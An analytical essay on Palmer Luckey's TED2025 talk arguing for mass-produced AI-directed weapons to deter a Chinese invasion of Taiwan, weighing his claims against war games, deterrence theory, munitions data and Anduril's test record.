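# Palmer Luckey's TED2025 talk, "The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III"

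## What Luckey said, and the company behind the talk

Palmer Luckey is an American inventor and entrepreneur who co-founded the weapons company Anduril Industries. On 8 April 2025 he spoke in Vancouver at TED2025, the yearly conference of the talks organisation TED. In *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey (2025) argued that the United States can keep China from invading Taiwan by mass-producing weapons directed by artificial intelligence (AI), and that refusing to build such weapons would be irresponsible. The recording runs about fifteen minutes, and the last four and a half are a conversation with the technologist Bilawal Sidhu. Corporate Event News' *Humanity Reimagined* (2025) reported that AI came up in nearly all of the conference's 88 talks. TED put the recording of Luckey's talk on YouTube on 25 April. It had 558,112 views there by 18 May, and 1,000,309 plays on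 TED's own site by 5 June.

Luckey, born in 1992, founded Oculus VR at 19. Its Rift headset revived interest in virtual reality, and Facebook bought the company in 2014. He left Facebook in March 2017. On stage he said that Facebook had fired him for giving $9,000 to "the wrong political candidate". The money went to a group campaigning for Donald Trump, and Facebook denies that politics had anything to do with his departure. Within months of leaving, he started Anduril with four others, three of them from the data-analysis company Palantir. One of those three, Brian Schimpf, is the chief executive, while Luckey is the company's public face.

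### From a lost war to a factory floor

Luckey opens the talk with a scenario in which China invades Taiwan. Chinese missiles destroy Taiwan's air bases and command centres before the island fires a shot, cyberattacks cripple its infrastructure, and an invasion fleet follows. The United States tries to respond but has, in Luckey's words, "Not enough weapons. Not enough platforms to carry those weapons." Swarms of anti-ship missiles sink its warships. Its precision munitions, the costly guided missiles and bombs that take a long time to replace, run out in eight days, though Luckey gave no source for that figure. Taiwan falls within weeks.

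Luckey said that Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the most advanced computer chips, so losing its factories would cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars and cause the worst depression in a century. He said the political damage would be even worse, because an autocracy would dictate the terms of international order, eroding individual freedoms and forcing smaller nations to submit.

Luckey blamed two groups for America's lack of readiness. He said the large defence contractors had come to prefer dividends and bureaucracy to invention, while Silicon Valley had abandoned the military and bet on China as a market. As a result, he said, a Tesla has better AI than any US aircraft, and a Snapchat filter has better computer vision than the military's most advanced sensors. These comparisons are stock company material, and nearly the same two appear in Anduril's manifesto, *Rebooting the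 Arsenal of Democracy*. Neither the manifesto nor the talk supports them with measurements.

Luckey's answer was Anduril, which he called "not a defense contractor, but a defense product company". Usually a government writes a specification and pays a contractor to meet it, so taxpayers pay for delays and failures. Anduril instead develops products with its investors' money and then offers them for sale. Luckey's example was Roadrunner, a reusable jet-powered interceptor that destroys drones, which he said went from a sketch on a napkin to use in combat in less than 24 months. In its first presentation to investors, Anduril promised to save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year by making tens of billions.

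That account somewhat simplifies the company's history. Luckey credited this approach with autonomous fighter jets for the US Air Force and school-bus-sized submarines for the Australian Navy. The fighter began at Blue Force Technologies, which Anduril bought in 2023, and the Air Force has since paid for part of its development. Anduril entered the submarine business by buying Dive Technologies in 2022. The company has spent its own money both on inventing products and on buying firms that had already invented them, and it also takes government development contracts.

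Luckey then turned from the company to deterrence. He said Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine because he believed he could win, and that countries go to war only "when they disagree as to who the victor will be". An adversary who knows he cannot compete will not start a war. But China has built up mass, meaning large numbers of weapons and of the ships, aircraft and vehicles that carry them. Luckey credited it with the world's largest navy, missile arsenal and standing ground force, and with 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. He proposed building simpler weapons that ordinary factories can make, with software that makes them smart enough to be effective, rather than matching China ship for ship. His model was American industry in the Second World War, when Ford turned out a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes.

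Luckey spent a few sentences of the prepared talk on ethics. He granted that the implications are serious, then said, "If the United States doesn't lead in this space, authoritarian regimes will." He also said, without offering evidence, that AI improves decisions, increases precision and reduces collateral damage.

### Autonomy, human control and Lattice

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The steps from finding a target to striking it make up the kill chain, and weapons differ in where along that chain a person has to act. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop an attack, but the weapon still counts as autonomous because the attack goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. With some weapons, such as sea mines that have been laid,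 nobody is in a position to intervene. A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes targets or actions to people, who then decide.

A single product can fall at several of these points, depending on how its owner uses it. Anduril's Bolt-M, a drone that fits in a backpack and carries a small warhead, lets its operator pick a target and an angle of attack, then flies the attack by itself. Although it flies itself, Bolt-M is not an autonomous weapon in the sense above when used this way, because a person chose the target.

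Lattice is the software that ties Anduril's hardware together. It merges data from many sensors (cameras and radars on towers, drones, submarines) into a single picture of what is where, and passes tasks to uncrewed systems in a position to act. *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war* (Scott-Stevenson) quotes the company's description of it as an "autonomous sensemaking and command & control platform". Lattice began in 2018 with surveillance towers near the US–Mexico border, and its aim has since grown considerably. *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles* (Terrill, 2026) reports an interview in which Luckey said that every sensor should serve every "effector", the military's word for whatever acts on a target, across all the services and allied forces.

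Luckey's argument for large numbers of weapons depends on this kind of software. If every drone needs a pilot, a million drones need a million pilots, and the United States is back to competing with China in manpower. Luckey said Lattice makes it possible to deploy "millions of weapons without risking millions of lives" and to update them "at the speed of code". But networked weapons can differ in how much they decide on their own. The same software could show a target to an officer and wait for approval, or send it straight to a missile.

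### The same war, replayed

Near the end of the prepared talk, Luckey replays the invasion, this time against a defence equipped the way he wants. China fires its missiles, autonomous systems respond within seconds, and no Chinese soldier reaches the shore. The table sorts the systems in this second scenario. Luckey did not specify how much control humans would have over any of them, so the right-hand column is an inference from how he described each one operating.

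| System | What it attacks | How much it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drones, which allies have stationed in the region | Bombers and cruise missiles on their way to Taiwan | A great deal. They launch within seconds and coordinate among themselves, which leaves a person time to supervise but hardly to approve each shot |
| Uncrewed submarines, drone warships and autonomous aircraft | Unnamed, presumably the invasion fleet | Unclear. They work alongside crewed forces, so a person could approve strikes for as long as communications hold |
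| Swarms of AI-piloted fighters | Chinese aircraft, in dogfights | The most. They react faster than any human could, so the software has to choose when to fire |
| Robotic sentries | The landing force | Unclear. A sentry could alert a soldier or shoot |
| "AI-assisted" long-range missiles and artillery | The landing force | Probably the least. The wording suggests decision support, with people giving the order |

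The middle column matters as much as the right-hand one. An interceptor that destroys a cruise missile kills nobody, while a sentry on a beach kills people and has to tell soldiers from everyone else. Luckey presented the two as parts of one system, but a listener can accept the interceptor without accepting the sentry.

### Killer robots and Pandora's box

Sidhu opened the conversation with the view that nobody should build killer robots. "I love killer robots," Luckey replied. He said that separating the design of a weapon from the moment of violence is not new, since pit traps and spike traps did it thousands of years ago and anti-ship mines do it now. Later he added missiles that home in on air-defence radar, the Aegis system on American destroyers, which can lock on and fire by itself, and the guns that protect most warships against incoming missiles. When journalists tell him not to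 open Pandora's box, he answers that it has been open for decades and that they are really asking him to close it, which the myth says is impossible.

Luckey said that ruling out a whole class of technology that might give better results is "an abdication of responsibility". He saw no moral high ground in refusing AI if that means using a mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. He also rejected remote control as an alternative, because large wars do not allow a "one-to-one ratio of people to systems" and an enemy who can jam the radio link can disable every remotely piloted weapon at once. Instead of a ban, he would ask in each case whether the use of AI is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it. Under the second condition, a person remains answerable for the use of force, but no one has to approve each attack. He did not mention the treaty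 talks on autonomous weapons.

TechRadar printed a version of the school-bus remark in which Luckey blames whoever makes a land mine that can't distinguish between targets, and presented it as a quotation from the TED conversation. Those words are not in the transcript. On stage, Luckey blamed the person who refuses to use AI, and Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* reports the remark in that form.

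Sidhu's last question was about the US Army's programme for augmented-reality headsets, which Anduril had recently taken over. Luckey returned to Lattice in his answer. He said soldiers and robots need a common view of the battlefield, and the headset has to compensate for the fact that people exchange data far less easily than robots do.

### The two arguments as premises

Without the scenarios and the jokes, the talk contains two arguments. One is about deterrence:

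1. The United States lacks the weapons, and the ships and aircraft to carry them, for a war over Taiwan.
2. States go to war only when they disagree about who would win.
3. The United States cannot match China's numbers by traditional means; only mass-produced weapons that AI directs can offset them.
4. If the United States and its allies deployed such weapons at scale, Beijing would change its estimate and expect to lose.

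Therefore China would not invade. This is deterrence by denial, preventing an attack by convincing the attacker it would fail. Luckey also spoke of making aggression "so costly that adversaries don't try", which is deterrence by punishment, convincing the attacker that its losses would outweigh its gains even if the attack succeeded. He treated the two as one idea, but the premises and both war scenarios are about denial.

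The other argument is about restrictions, and its numbering continues from the first:

5. Weapons that act without a human decision at the moment of violence are old, and armed forces already rely on them.
6. Refusing to put AI into weapons can cause more harm than using it.
7. Remote control cannot replace autonomy, because it fails at scale and under jamming.
8. Authoritarian rivals will build these weapons whatever the United States does.

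Luckey therefore argued that governments should judge each use of autonomous weapons separately rather than ban them all. He made the point about rivals in his prepared talk and the rest in his conversation with Sidhu.

### What Anduril stands to gain

Luckey was open about building weapons for a living. Three months before the talk, his company, Anduril, had announced a $1 billion factory in Ohio to mass-produce autonomous weapons, so he was recommending to the country an approach his company had just committed to.

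The bet has paid off for investors so far. Their last valuation of Anduril before the talk, in August 2024, was $14 billion. A funding round in May 2026 valued it at $61 billion, and in July *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) reported discussions of a still higher figure. Most recently, in October 2026, the company let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) put the valuation in that sale at about $90 billion, against revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025. A valuation of about forty times revenue makes sense only if governments buy autonomous weapons in roughly the quantities the talk called for.

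Two contracts suggest that they may. In March 2026 the US Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $20 billion, about nine times the company's revenue the previous year, though the Army has not promised to spend that much. In October the company announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion.

Luckey has made the same case elsewhere. He gave a keynote at a defence forum in Taiwan in September 2026, nine months after China sanctioned him for his part in arms sales to the island. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he favoured the United States acting as the "world gun store" rather than the world police, because he thinks the country has no political appetite for another large ground war on someone else's behalf. Terrill reported in October that Luckey still wants simpler designs, so that car factories can make missiles and tractor factories can make aircraft.

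He now also has a formal role in advising the Pentagon. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. The study is meant to identify the capabilities that American forces will need. Its findings are due after 120 days, in late January 2027, as a classified report with a public rollout. Demarest (2026), in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*, pointed out that Luckey's and Musk's companies both hold large Pentagon contracts. Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in the same speech. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) describes it as a four-star command, due by October 2027, for spreading autonomous warfare across all the services.

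Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, charged that the two announcements invite conflicts of interest. That seems right, since a man who sells autonomous weapons is helping to lead the study of which weapons the Pentagon will need. Dina reported that Schimpf, asked about Luckey's ties to the administration, said of the company's contracts, "We win based on the merits." The conflict of interest is a reason to check Luckey's premises against sources that do not depend on Anduril, though it does not make any of them false.

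## Would an autonomous arsenal deter an invasion of Taiwan?

Luckey's claim that the United States is unready for a war over Taiwan rests on a few figures, and he gave no sources for them on stage. The shipbuilding ratio comes from a US Office of Naval Intelligence slide that became public in 2023. It put China's shipyard capacity at about 23.2 million tons and America's at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 to 1. Most of that tonnage is merchant shipping, so the ratio is more useful for judging who could replace losses in a long war than for estimating how many warships each side would have at the start.

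Luckey's figure for Taiwan's share of advanced chips probably comes from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which found that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona too. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Luckey's "tens of trillions" is higher and would require losses that continue for years.

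The source of the eight-day figure is harder to identify. Luckey also gave it on Shawn Ryan's podcast, according to OutKick's *War With China Features Horrible Problem For America, Weapons Expert Reveals*. The closest published match covers only one weapon, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which aircraft can fire from outside the reach of most Chinese air defences. In slides published by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, American forces use up every LRASM in three to seven days, while stocks of a related missile, the JASSM-ER, last about thirty.

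Other estimates also cover only some munitions. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick told that committee, after running a tabletop exercise for it, that the United States would run out of "preferred munitions" in the early days. Fortune (2025) reported that Tara Murphy Dougherty, who runs the defence software company Govini, told a conference that "some munitions" could be gone in seven days. The bleakest estimate, in the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System*, is that demand would exceed supply within days for many of the most critical munitions. Even that is narrower than Luckey's claim that the United States would exhaust its whole arsenal of precision munitions in eight days.

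### What happened in the war games

A side can run out of its best missile early and still win. For *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) played a wargame of a 2026 Chinese invasion 24 times at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A foundation grant paid for the work. Teams commanded each side, each turn covered three and a half days of the war, and fixed rules rather than an umpire's judgment determined the results of the fighting. The designers based some rules on history, such as the pace of landings at Normandy and Okinawa, and others on weapons data. For example, they gave each interceptor a 70 percent chance of stopping a missile, so two interceptors fired at the same missile had a 91 percent chance of stopping it.

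| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, three runs | Taiwan resists, the United States joins at once and can fight from its bases in Japan | Two decisive Chinese defeats, and one stalemate leaning against China |
| Pessimistic, 18 or 19 runs (the published text gives both numbers) | The JASSM-ER cannot hit ships at sea; in many runs the United States also enters late or Taiwan fights poorly | Three decisive Chinese defeats; the others undecided after two to five weeks, with Taipei still in Taiwanese hands |
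| Optimistic, two runs | Aircraft disperse to more airfields, among other changes | Two decisive Chinese defeats |
| Taiwan alone, one run | No outside help | Chinese troops reach the presidential palace after ten weeks |
| "Ragnarok", one run | Japan refuses the use of its bases, and China can neutralise American bombers | Chinese victory |

In the scenario Luckey describes, the United States intervenes and Taiwan still falls within weeks. In the war game, Taiwan held out for ten weeks without help, although Cancian and colleagues note that a real government might surrender sooner. When the United States intervened, China won only in a scenario that the designers built to find out what China would need to win.

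Winning still involved heavy losses. In every base run the United States lost two aircraft carriers and between 7 and 20 other large warships, along with 168 to 372 aircraft. China lost an average of 138 ships, including 90 percent of its landing fleet. The United States used up its roughly 450 LRASMs within a week each time. The base runs were so short because it also had several thousand JASSM-ERs, which the designers assumed could hit ships to some extent. Without that assumption most runs ended in stalemate. Luckey was right that the number of missiles can decide such a war, but he presented the outcome of an unusually bad case as the expected one.

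Luckey may have had other war games in mind. The Pentagon's classified games reportedly go worse for the United States, and Cancian and colleagues guess at several reasons. Some games cover only the first few days, when the defenders are weakest, and others are meant to expose weaknesses rather than predict the outcome. In many, a panel of experts decides the results by judgement. Because the results are classified, outsiders can't check which approach is more accurate.

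### American stocks after the Iran war

The game used the munitions stocks its designers expected the United States to have in 2026, but the United States has since fired a large part of them at Iran. Fox News reported CSIS estimates that U.S. forces used more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, more than 1,000 JASSMs, and between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors, over half of the pre-war stock, in the 39 days of fighting before the spring ceasefire. Exact inventories are classified, but according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, the war consumed about a third of the JASSMs, a family of missiles the United States relied on heavily in the game's base runs.

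The shortage has already constrained policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) reports that the Pentagon moved weapons out of Asia to refill its stocks in the Middle East, and that President Trump called off a major attack on Iran in July, reportedly because of a lack of interceptors. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon has no overall plan for rebuilding. John (2026), in *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China*, quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who blames an arsenal of "exquisite, expensive, and hard to produce" systems and wants cheaper precise weapons from commercial factories. Luckey offers a similar diagnosis and remedy.

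Analysts disagree about whether low stocks invite an attack. Seth Jones, who heads the defence department at CSIS, wrote after the Iran war that it is hard to believe "empty bins" will deter China. In CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* he says that several key missiles take three to four years to produce and that the shortage predates the Iran war. His colleague Park (2026), in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, called the years of rebuilding a "window of vulnerability". Yet the Association of Defense Communities' *Analysis Finds Iran War Significantly Depleted Munition Storage* (2026) reports that that study's analysts considered the remaining stocks high enough to deter. By November, Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short.

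Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* argues against alarm over low stockpiles, because no particular number of missiles marks the point where deterrence fails. An attacker would face larger unknowns: who strikes first, whose communications survive, whether the war spreads or turns nuclear, and whose economy fails first. Any of these could go against China. This argument seems right about a cautious government, but it is less reassuring about one that feels it has to act.

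Luckey is right that capacity is short, and the shortage has worsened since he spoke. His remedy also has independent support. Jones estimates that the United States and Taiwan need at least hundreds of thousands of cheap drones, but adds that "drones are not sufficient" and that crewed bombers, fighters and submarines remain necessary. Luckey also spoke of augmenting crewed fleets rather than replacing them.

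### Do states fight only when they disagree about the winner?

Luckey's theory of war comes from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, whether or not Luckey knows it. In *The Causes of War* (1973), Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and usually end when fighting leads them to agree. Luckey makes the stronger claim that wars begin only when there is such a disagreement.

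The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such disagreements don't end in a bargain. Because war is destructive, some division of the prize should leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. China puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while the defender puts China's chance at 0.4. China expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war and will accept no less. The defender expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will give up at most 0.5. No deal satisfies both, and the result is the war that Blainey and Luckey describe. If both sides put China's chance at 0.6, any deal that gives China between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

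Fearon pointed out that each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word, and talking may not resolve the disagreement. He also described a cause of war that requires no disagreement, which he called a commitment problem. A state may fight now because it cannot trust its rival to keep a bargain after the rival has grown stronger.

The same numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the prize yields 1 in each of ten periods, the winner of a war keeps it for all remaining periods, and war damage reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per remaining period. Both sides agree that China's chance of winning is 0.6 now and will drop to 0.3 after one period, when the defender's new arsenal arrives. Attacking at once is worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5.0 to China. If China waits, the defender can concede the whole prize for the first period, but after that it will concede at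 most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 per period, because it would rather fight than concede more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 to China, so China attacks early. The defender could promise larger concessions later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise.

The example assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, care only about average outcomes, and know the timetable, and that a war settles the matter for good. The result is also fragile. If each side loses 0.13 per period from war instead of 0.1, attacking is worth 4.7 and peace up to 4.87, so a deal is possible again. A deal is also possible if China's chance of winning falls by 0.05 per period over six periods instead of all at once, because the defender can then offer enough at every stage to prevent an attack. In a war between nuclear powers, each side could lose far more than 0.13. The example illustrates a risk of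 sudden, well-advertised rearmament, but it is far from enough to predict that China will attack.

Luckey told his audience that autonomous weapons are how "we prevent a repeat of Pearl Harbor". Pearl Harbor is an awkward precedent for him, since Japan attacked partly because American rearmament was under way but not finished. Congress had voted in July 1940 to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 percent, and Japanese naval planners expected the balance to worsen every year after 1941. An American oil embargo gave Japan even more reason not to wait. Its leaders attacked even though many of them doubted they could win a long war. The United States is again low on missiles and has announced that a larger arsenal is coming.

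### Denial, cost and resolve

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). In the example above, denial lowers China's chance of winning, and punishment increases the losses it would suffer by fighting. Luckey conflated the two, although his scenarios are about denial.

The distinction between punishment and denial affects which weapons to buy and how dangerous they would be to use. Punishing China severely would probably mean attacking its territory or its trade. Cancian and colleagues advise against counting on strikes on the mainland, since a president might forbid them for fear of nuclear escalation. Denial can concentrate on the invasion fleet, which would be less risky for a president to order, so Beijing has more reason to believe that it would happen.

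In Luckey's second scenario, however, no Chinese soldier reaches the shore, whereas Chinese troops always landed in the war game. Cancian and colleagues allow that a future force with very large numbers of anti-ship missiles might prevent even a first landing, but not by 2026. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, has a more modest aim for uncrewed weapons. Jones's CSIS brief quotes his plan, known as Hellscape, to make the Taiwan Strait an "unmanned hellscape" for a month, which "buys me the time for the rest of everything". China also still attacks in Luckey's scenario. He describes a successful defence, but not Beijing foreseeing defeat and deciding not to invade.

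Beijing might also anticipate such an arsenal and choose something other than an invasion, such as a blockade. In July 2025 CSIS presented a newer war game about a blockade of Taiwan. At the launch, the retired Marine colonel Mark Cancian said that many of its scenarios produced "huge convoy battles" (transcript in CSIS, *Report Launch*, 2025). Robotic sentries on a beach do nothing against a blockade. Uncrewed submarines and escorts might help, but Luckey's talk covers only invasion.

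Uncrewed weapons might strengthen deterrence in a way that Luckey barely mentioned. Cancian and colleagues worry that China could attack because it expects the United States to stay out rather than lose carriers and thousands of lives. If the first American losses were drones, a president would have less reason to stay out, and Beijing would have less reason to expect that. The counterargument is that a country proves its commitment by risking lives. Unlike a warehouse of drones, American troops stationed in an ally's country signal to an attacker that killing them means war with the United States.

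### How to show an enemy what software can do

A weapon deters only if the enemy knows about it. Satellites can count ships, missile launchers and factories, but they can't show how well a drone swarm coordinates under radio jamming. A state that demonstrates this in detail also helps its rival find a counter. Brendan Green and Austin Long studied this dilemma through Cold War cases in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) and concluded that revealing a secret capability makes most sense when the rival can do little about it, or when the state has other ways to do the same job.

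Software partly fits this rule. Showing a weapon helps a rival less if an engineer can patch its weaknesses within days, and Luckey did promise fast updates. But a rival who watched last year's exercise then knows little about this year's version, and every government has a motive to claim that its secret software works, so Fearon's reason for distrusting talk applies especially strongly here. A hidden software advantage could widen the disagreement about who would win, which on Luckey's own theory makes war more likely.

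A government can partly solve this problem by demonstrating results while hiding methods, for instance by letting observers see how many target boats a swarm sinks. It can also use a weapon in another war, though everyone who watches will learn from it. Paparo announced the effect he wants and said only that the means are classified. Large numbers of weapons are easier to show than clever software, which suggests that the size of Luckey's arsenal would deter more than its AI.

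### Miscalculation and the fear of backing down

Few published critiques address Luckey's talk directly. One that does is *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire*, a 2026 article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs. Much of the article attacks Luckey's character, but it also makes two arguments about deterrence. One is that ruinous wars still happen because leaders miscalculate or feel they cannot back down. Its examples are the First World War, which the great powers blundered into in 1914, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly blundered into another ruinous war.

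Deterrence theorists have a good explanation for the outbreak of war in 1914. Stephen Van Evera argued in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) that Europe's governments went to war so readily because they believed attacking was advantageous and waiting was dangerous. Weapons that visibly favour the defender counter both beliefs. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev considered the likely consequences of war and stepped back, although luck played a large part.

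An autonomous arsenal would deter an invasion only if its weapons could survive a first strike. In the war game, missiles caused about 90 percent of allied aircraft losses by hitting planes on the ground. The drones would need to be scattered and hidden, because keeping them at a few known bases would tempt China to strike first in a crisis. Luckey said that allies would already have the drones in the region, but he did not say how they would protect them.

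An attack driven by the fear of backing down is harder to deter with weapons. A Chinese leader who believed that Taiwan was about to become permanently independent might attack at poor odds, because he could lose his position by doing nothing. Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen therefore argue in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2023) that threats have to come with assurances. China must believe that if it refrains from attacking, the United States and Taiwan will not use the time to change the island's status. Luckey's talk included the threat but no such assurance.

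Current Affairs also argues that Luckey assumes the United States will use its strength only in defence, though its history, from Vietnam to the Iran war, suggests otherwise. Interceptors and sea mines around Taiwan may be of little use for conquering anyone, but the arsenal Luckey wants also includes long-range missiles and drones. The past year supports the magazine's argument. The United States and Israel started the war with Iran, and American forces fought it with missiles they would need against China and one-way attack drones that cost about $35,000 each. Weapons bought to deter one country can be used against another, and using them up can weaken that deterrence.

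### Do uncrewed weapons make war more likely?

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments may fight more readily if machines replace their soldiers, because fewer deaths among their own troops make a war politically easier to start. They say this removes a restraint on attacking weak opponents and encourages strong opponents to engage in small clashes that could escalate. They base this argument on incentives and did not test it experimentally.

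Erik Lin-Greenberg found experimentally that drones can have a calming effect once a crisis has begun. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he put national security professionals through simulated crises that differed only in whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint, since they had nobody to avenge or rescue. Trump's response after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019 fits this pattern. He called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make states more willing to start military operations but less likely to escalate them.

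People piloted his drones remotely, and the side that showed restraint had lost only a machine. Neither condition holds in Luckey's scenario. The weapons act on their own within seconds, and they sink Chinese ships with thousands of people aboard, so Beijing would have many deaths to avenge. The finding applies better to the months before a war, when Chinese and American drones might collide or shoot each other down without killing anyone.

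A RAND Corporation war game comes closer to what Luckey proposes. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game in which players managed a confrontation in East Asia, with both sides relying heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The report also concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones because they put lives at stake. One game is weak evidence, but it points to a risk in the speed Luckey advertised. A drone force that responds before anyone can think is useful against a real missile attack but dangerous if the apparent attack is a radar error or a single stray launch.

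## Can the weapons do what the talk describes?

Luckey's second scenario requires the weapons to be near Taiwan already when China fires its first missiles, and in large enough numbers to fight a fleet and an air force. They must coordinate through Lattice while China jams their radio links, and factories must replace the ones the defenders lose. His third premise is that only mass-produced weapons directed by AI can offset China's numbers. He offered no test results for any of this, but his company and the Pentagon have since built up a record.

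### Lattice at sea and in Ukraine

In May 2025, a month after the talk, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints part of the Wall Street Journal's November account. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and military personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine in the morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats stopped. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

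According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that large exercises are the right place for such problems to surface, and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. That is reasonable, but the way the boats failed is a concern for Luckey's plan. If each of 30 boats had an independent one-in-ten chance of breaking down, the odds of losing more than a dozen together would be well under one in 100,000, but a fault in shared software can stop them all at once. Updates "at the speed of code" can spread mistakes as quickly as repairs.

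Ukraine is the closest thing to a test under real jamming. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, another investigation from November 2025, draws on interviews with more than a dozen people. It found that Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones, which look like miniature helicopters, early in the war, and that Russian electronic warfare defeated many of their flight plans. In 2023, the company also sent about 100 of its Altius drones, winged aircraft that can carry sensors or a warhead. dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing* relays complaints about Altius from fighters of Ukraine's security service, and Ukrainian units stopped using the drone in 2024.

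Anduril concedes the early trouble, writing that jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Its engineers redesigned Ghost with Ukrainian feedback, and the company says the new model, Ghost X, met higher standards both in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests. A British-led fund paid £30 million for more Altius drones in 2025, and Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied. Ukraine's armed forces keep weapons' performance secret, so outsiders can't tell how well the later versions work. The drones were also used in small numbers on separate missions, and no public test has yet shown hundreds of Anduril's weapons coordinating while an enemy jams them.

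### Failed tests and finished products

The November reports also covered failures on land and in the air. In August 2025, before a planned flight, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, the autonomous fighter that the Air Force calls the YFQ-44A. That month, a test of Anvil, an interceptor drone, started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon. In November, two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. On the day of those tests, the Pentagon announced another purchase of the drones, worth up to $50 million.

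A spokesperson for Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. The company wrote "we do fail … a lot", and said the failures in the news were a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests it runs each year. A developer that never fails in testing is probably testing too gently, so the crashes alone prove little. A failure rate would be much better evidence, but Anduril has not published one. It said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but that figure doesn't show how many flights went as planned. Anduril's defense is also more convincing for a prototype like Fury than for Altius, which the company was already describing as battle-ready and selling to Ukraine and Taiwan.

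Some products have done well. In November 2025 Anduril delivered the first Ghost Shark, the large uncrewed submarine Luckey mentioned on stage, to Australia ahead of schedule. Fury first flew in late October 2025, 556 days after development began, according to Cushman in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*. That is fast for a military jet, even though the count starts in April 2024, when the Air Force picked Anduril to build the aircraft, and leaves out the earlier design work at Blue Force Technologies.

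The Air Force awarded production contracts in June 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). By September, Fury had flown alongside crewed F-35s, but Anduril was still working toward a true demonstration of the two operating as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). Luckey describes swarms of AI pilots that win dogfights, a capability well beyond that demonstration.

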